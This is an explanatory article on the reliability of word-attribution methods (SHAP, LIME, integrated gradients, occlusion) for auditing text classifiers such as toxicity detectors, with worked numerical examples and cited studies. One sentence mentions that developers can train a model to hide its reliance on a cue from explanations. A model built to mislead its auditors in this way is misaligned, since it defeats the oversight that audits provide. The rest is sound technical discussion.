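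Wang and colleagues suggest that the bias-reduction methods change a model's attributions by changing how it behaves. Gradients are especially vulnerable because rescaling a model's internal numbers can change its gradients, as it can change concept vectors, without changing its outputs.

Occlusion avoids this problem because it measures changes in the output, but it can fail for another reason. Suppose a retrained classifier adds 0.30 to the score for any mention of a religion. Deleting "Muslim" lowers the score by 0.30, while swapping it for "Christian" changes nothing. Occlusion would make this classifier look less fair than one that adds 0.20 for "Muslim" and nothing for "Christian", although the first is fair by the swapping measure.

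An auditor choosing between classifiers should therefore swap the terms and measure the difference, which takes one extra run per swap. Unfairness on the held-out comments predicted unfairness on new ones, but neither explanations nor direct measurement could predict which version would have the smallest gaps in accuracy or error rates between groups. Those gaps depend on how often the classifier is wrong about each group, so estimating them requires gold labels, probably more than a few hundred.

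## When does an explanation point to the wrong cause?

Tests with planted tokens show that a word ranking can miss the cue that decides a label, as gradient times input often did on BERT, but they don't show why. An auditor needs to know the reason because using a different baseline removes some errors, while others affect every available method.

### Preferences that come from the method

Applying an explanation method to a classifier that has learned nothing can show what the method itself adds. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset mixed full stops and commas, another mixed "table", "the" and full stops, and a third put a set of punctuation marks in random orders. The classifiers did about as well as guessing. No position or token predicted the label, so an unbiased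 method should have ranked each position and each kind of token first about equally often.

The table shows how far the top-ranked tokens were from that even spread, where 0 means no preference and 1 is the maximum. Each range covers the three datasets.

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token, BERT | Token, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.39–0.53 | 0.05–0.66 | 0.04–0.34 | 0.01–0.56 |
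| Gradient times input | 0.18–0.37 | 0.05–0.36 | 0.02–0.16 | 0.04–0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11–0.23 | 0.04–0.16 | 0.02–0.07 | 0.10–0.18 |
| LIME | 0.15–0.24 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.03–0.20 | 0.03–0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.19–0.26 | 0.10–0.26 | 0.02–0.19 | 0.03–0.22 |

The 0.66 comes from the full stops and commas, where the gradient strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Integrated gradients had a weaker position preference there but favoured full stops over commas. ModernBERT had weaker position preferences than BERT on two of the three datasets but stronger token preferences on all three. Results also varied with the random seed, which sets a network's starting values. Between two training runs of the same network, the spread over positions differed by an average of 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT.

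Some of these preferences may accurately describe the networks. A classifier trained on random labels may still happen to respond more to the first token than to the tenth. But the methods' preferences differed even though they all explained the same networks, so the networks can't fully account for them.

The preferences may also be smaller when there are relevant words to find. Kamp and colleagues trained the same networks to detect statements about cause and effect, using texts made of three sentences in every possible order. On ModernBERT, the preference for one sentence position was at most 0.11 in texts with causal statements and 0.03 in texts without. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for 20 positions. In texts without causal statements, the methods highlighted more punctuation and words like "the", since there was no causal verb to pick.

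An auditor can test a word-ranking method by training a copy of the toxicity classifier on shuffled labels and running the method on it. If the first word of each comment tends to rank highest in the copy, a high rank for first words in the real audit is weak evidence that the toxicity label depends on them.

### When methods agree

Another safeguard is to run several methods and trust the words they agree on, though they often agree on little. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two runs of a single method can also differ if it tests only some of the possible combinations of features. By default, the standard Kernel SHAP software tests 2,048 combinations plus two for each feature (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021, *To trust or not to trust an explanation*). For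 a 20-word comment, that is 2,088 combinations out of more than a million. The auditor should repeat the run to check that the ranking holds.

A method that disagrees with all the others is suspect, though agreement is weak evidence that the methods are right. For every combination of network and artificial dataset, the method that differed most from the rest also had the strongest position preference.

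Xie and Al-Moubayed used three methods to attribute the output of a sentiment probe to 116 internal features of a small GPT-2 model. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input ranked the features fairly similarly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers then changed each feature and measured how much this shifted GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The size of the attribution scores correlated only weakly with the size of these effects, at 0.20 to 0.28. The sign of the scores did not predict the direction of the effects, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.03.

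Some of the mismatch may arise because the scores explain the probe, while the effects were measured on GPT-2. But a simpler probe from the same study shows how methods can agree and still be wrong. This probe just adds up weighted features, so all three methods multiply a feature's weight by its difference from the reference average, as in the paragraph-count example, and they agree perfectly. The sentences explained and the reference sentences were random samples of the same film reviews, so the average difference was close to zero and its sign was mostly due to chance. The scores had a correlation of −0.05 with the direction of the measured effects, compared with 0.41 for the probe's weights alone. Running all three methods would only have repeated the same chance error. Skurla and colleagues' correlation r also avoids this problem.

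The methods also all failed to locate deleted sentiment signals much better than chance, although GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction after 77% of the deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word changes many features slightly, so none stands out.

### One word, several questions

Methods often disagree because a word's contribution depends on what the auditor compares it with. In the invented parking sentence, "Muslim" contributes 0.20 compared with no word, 0.19 compared with "tall", and 0.14 compared with "Christian". All three figures are correct, but only the comparison with "Christian" shows whether the classifier treats the two religions differently.

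How an explanation ranks words also depends on which output the method explains. Suppose that removing "idiot" from a very abusive comment lowers the probability of "toxic" from 0.98 to 0.90, and removing "gay" from a milder one lowers it from 0.50 to 0.40. Measured in probability, "gay" has the larger effect, at 0.10 compared with 0.08. But many tools explain the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On that scale "idiot" has an effect of 1.69 and "gay" 0.41, so the ranking reverses.

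With SHAP, the answer also depends on what fills in for missing words. Suppose a classifier gives 0.70 to any comment containing "gay" and 0.10 to all others, and ignores the word "marriage". "Gay" appears in 10% of all comments but in half of those that contain "marriage". For a comment with both words, the Shapley values depend on how SHAP fills the gaps:

| How SHAP fills the gaps | "gay" | "marriage" |
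|---|---|---|
| With words from randomly chosen comments | 0.54 | 0 |
| With words that usually accompany the ones that remain | 0.42 | 0.12 |

"Marriage" gets an attribution of 0.12 although the classifier ignores it, because its presence makes "gay" more likely. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree in general only when the features are statistically independent, which words in a sentence are not. An auditor who wants to know what the classifier uses should fill the gaps at random. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist to get researchers who publish attributions to report choices such as how they filled the gaps.

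### Cues that occur together

Correlated words cause a second problem, which no choice of reference can remove. Suppose "queer" and "pride" nearly always appear together in the training comments. One training run may produce a classifier that relies mainly on "queer", and another may produce an equally accurate one that relies mainly on "pride". *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair of cues) at once. A ranking that is faithful to both classifiers has to change between runs, one that stays the same is wrong about one of them, and one that leaves the two words tied is incomplete.

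The paper's remedy is to average the explanations of many trained models. This makes sense for a researcher who wants to know which words predict toxicity in general. It suits an auditor less well, because a website runs one particular classifier, and if that classifier relies on "pride", the audit should find this. The auditor also can't assume that an explanation of a retrained copy applies to the original.

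A cue can also receive a large score without being associated with the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes suppressor variables, which don't predict the label themselves but help a model to correct another cue. In its medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so the model needs the patient's age to interpret it.

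In a text example, a toxicity classifier might receive two counts, the total number of insults in a comment and the number inside quotation marks. Polite people often quote an insult to object to it, so the best rule subtracts the quoted insults from the total. If rude and polite people quote insults equally often, the second count has no association with toxicity. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients still give it a large negative score, and Haufe and colleagues list all three among the methods that give importance to suppressors like this one. An auditor might conclude that the classifier treats quotation as a sign of politeness.

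An auditor could correct this impression by editing the comment itself. Deleting one quoted insult lowers both counts by one and leaves the classifier's score unchanged. The attribution describes the classifier's arithmetic correctly, but the auditor draws the wrong conclusion from it. This kind of mistake is especially easy to make with detectors of AI-generated text that use dozens of related measurements.

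### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even if an auditor has settled all these choices and can calculate every score exactly, using the scores to infer how a model behaves can be no better than random guessing. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is complete, in a different sense from the one above, if its scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output and the baseline output. It is linear if, whenever the classifier is a sum of two functions, each word's score is the sum of its scores for those functions. The theorem also assumes that the model could have learned functions of many different shapes, which is true of neural networks.

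An invented example shows how this can happen. Two classifiers score the comment "My dog is sick", and the auditor removes "dog", "sick" or both:

| Words present | Classifier P | Classifier Q |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Only "dog" | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Only "sick" | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.40 |

P adds a fixed amount for each word. Q scores either word alone as a likely insult but gives a lower score when they appear together, since the comment is then probably about a pet. For both classifiers, the Shapley value of "sick" is 0.20 and that of "dog" is 0.10. Q's value for "sick" is the average of a rise of 0.50 when the word is added without "dog" and a fall of 0.10 when it is added to "dog". Deleting "sick" from the comment therefore raises Q's score by 0.10, but it lowers P's by 0.20. An auditor who has only the Shapley values can't tell whether deleting the word will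 raise or lower the score.

The theorem is about what anyone can infer from attribution scores, even if all the methods agree. Sarpong and Commey instead present it as proof that the methods must disagree. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it proves that misleading cases exist, not that they are common. Integrated gradients found planted tokens in many of the tests by Bastings and colleagues. Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiments on tables and images, so we don't yet know how often text classifiers behave like Q.

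Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model repeatedly to find out. To learn what happens without "sick", the auditor can delete the word and read the new score. This method is called occlusion, and the theorem doesn't cover it because occlusion scores need not add up to the total.

Misleading cases can also be deliberate, since developers can train a model to hide its reliance on a cue from explanations.

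### Texts that nobody would write

Deleting a word can leave a broken sentence such as "I am a", and the classifier may react to the broken sentence instead of the missing word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's output on such inputs reflects extrapolation, not the word's actual role. The problem affects occlusion, LIME and SHAP because they all remove or replace words.

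It also affects two popular tests of whether an explanation is faithful. If f is the probability of the label that the classifier chose for the full text x, then

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the highlighted words)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the highlighted words)

A good explanation has low sufficiency, meaning the highlighted words are enough to produce the label, and high comprehensiveness, meaning the label depends on them. Both tests use texts that nobody would write, and the input in a sufficiency test may be a single word.

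The tests can also contradict each other. Suppose a classifier gives "You are an idiot and a moron" a score of 0.90. One explanation highlights "idiot" and another highlights "you":

| Highlighted word | Score with only this word | Score without this word | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| "you" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

"Idiot" does better on sufficiency because that word alone is almost enough to produce the high score. It does worse on comprehensiveness because "moron" keeps the score high when "idiot" is removed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these tests and a third can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of test should depend on the claim made in the explanation. If a website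 tells a user that it removed this comment because of "idiot", the user may assume that the comment would have been fine without that word. Comprehensiveness tests that claim, which is false here.

Single values are hard to interpret as well. In an example from *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), a classifier rated the words "the greatest family-oriented" as more positive than the full text they came from, which makes the sufficiency negative. Kamp and colleagues tried both tests on their random-label classifiers, and every method scored within 0.07 of zero, because a classifier that has learned nothing gives much the same probability whichever words remain. The tests therefore didn't reveal the gradient's strong bias toward certain positions.

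Softer versions of the tests avoid deleting whole words. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) instead randomly sets some of the numbers representing each word to zero. The sufficiency test zeroes more of them in words with low attribution scores, and the comprehensiveness test zeroes more in words with high scores. However, no real text produces these partly zeroed representations either.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs trained their language model, Steerling-8B, with placeholders in random positions throughout, so replacing a word with a placeholder gives it the kind of input it was trained on. A developer can train a classifier in a similar way, but an auditor who adds this step afterwards changes the classifier, and the explanation then describes the new version. For a classifier already in use, it is safer to make edits that leave a natural sentence, as Ravuru and Srivastava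 did by having a language model rewrite whole comments.

### How people read highlights

Even an accurate explanation can mislead its reader. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff and colleagues showed crowd workers texts with word attribution scores and asked how important each word was. The answers depended on the scores, but also on word length, sentence length, the scores of other words in the sentence, and how many examples the person had already seen.

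Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found similar effects with 150 sentences from Wikipedia. A word's length, capitalization and grammatical role changed how important it seemed to readers. This happened with both random scores and SHAP values, so the effects came from the readers, not the classifier. If "gay" and "homosexuals" had identical scores in a toxicity audit, readers could still think one mattered more. Schuff and colleagues developed two display adjustments that compensated for word length and repeated exposure.

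Readers also tend to treat a highlight as a reason. Someone who sees "disgusting" highlighted may assume that the classifier recognised contempt, but the highlight shows only that the word affected the output. Some evaluations give higher scores to explanations that invite such assumptions. In one task from *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019), people see only the highlighted words and guess the label, and the explanation method scores points when the guess matches the classifier's label. A method that picked the words people associate with each label would do well, even if the classifier ignored those words. Another task in the paper, in which people use highlights to choose the better of two classifiers, is closer to what an auditor does.

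Written explanations can be just as convincing when the AI is wrong as when it is right. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), people relied on the explanation at nearly the same rate whether the AI's output was correct or incorrect, and those who relied on it reported almost equal trust in both cases. Participants in a study of fake-review detection, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), found prose more convincing than highlighted words, which they often criticised as arbitrary because nothing connected them to the decision.

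*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation by the share of the answers people accepted that were wrong. The share was highest when the explanation argued only for the AI's answer and lowest when it gave points for and against. The study didn't test whether people misjudge how a classifier works, but an audit report could also give evidence for and against its explanation. Next to a flagged comment with "gay" highlighted, it could show comments containing "gay" that the classifier didn't flag.
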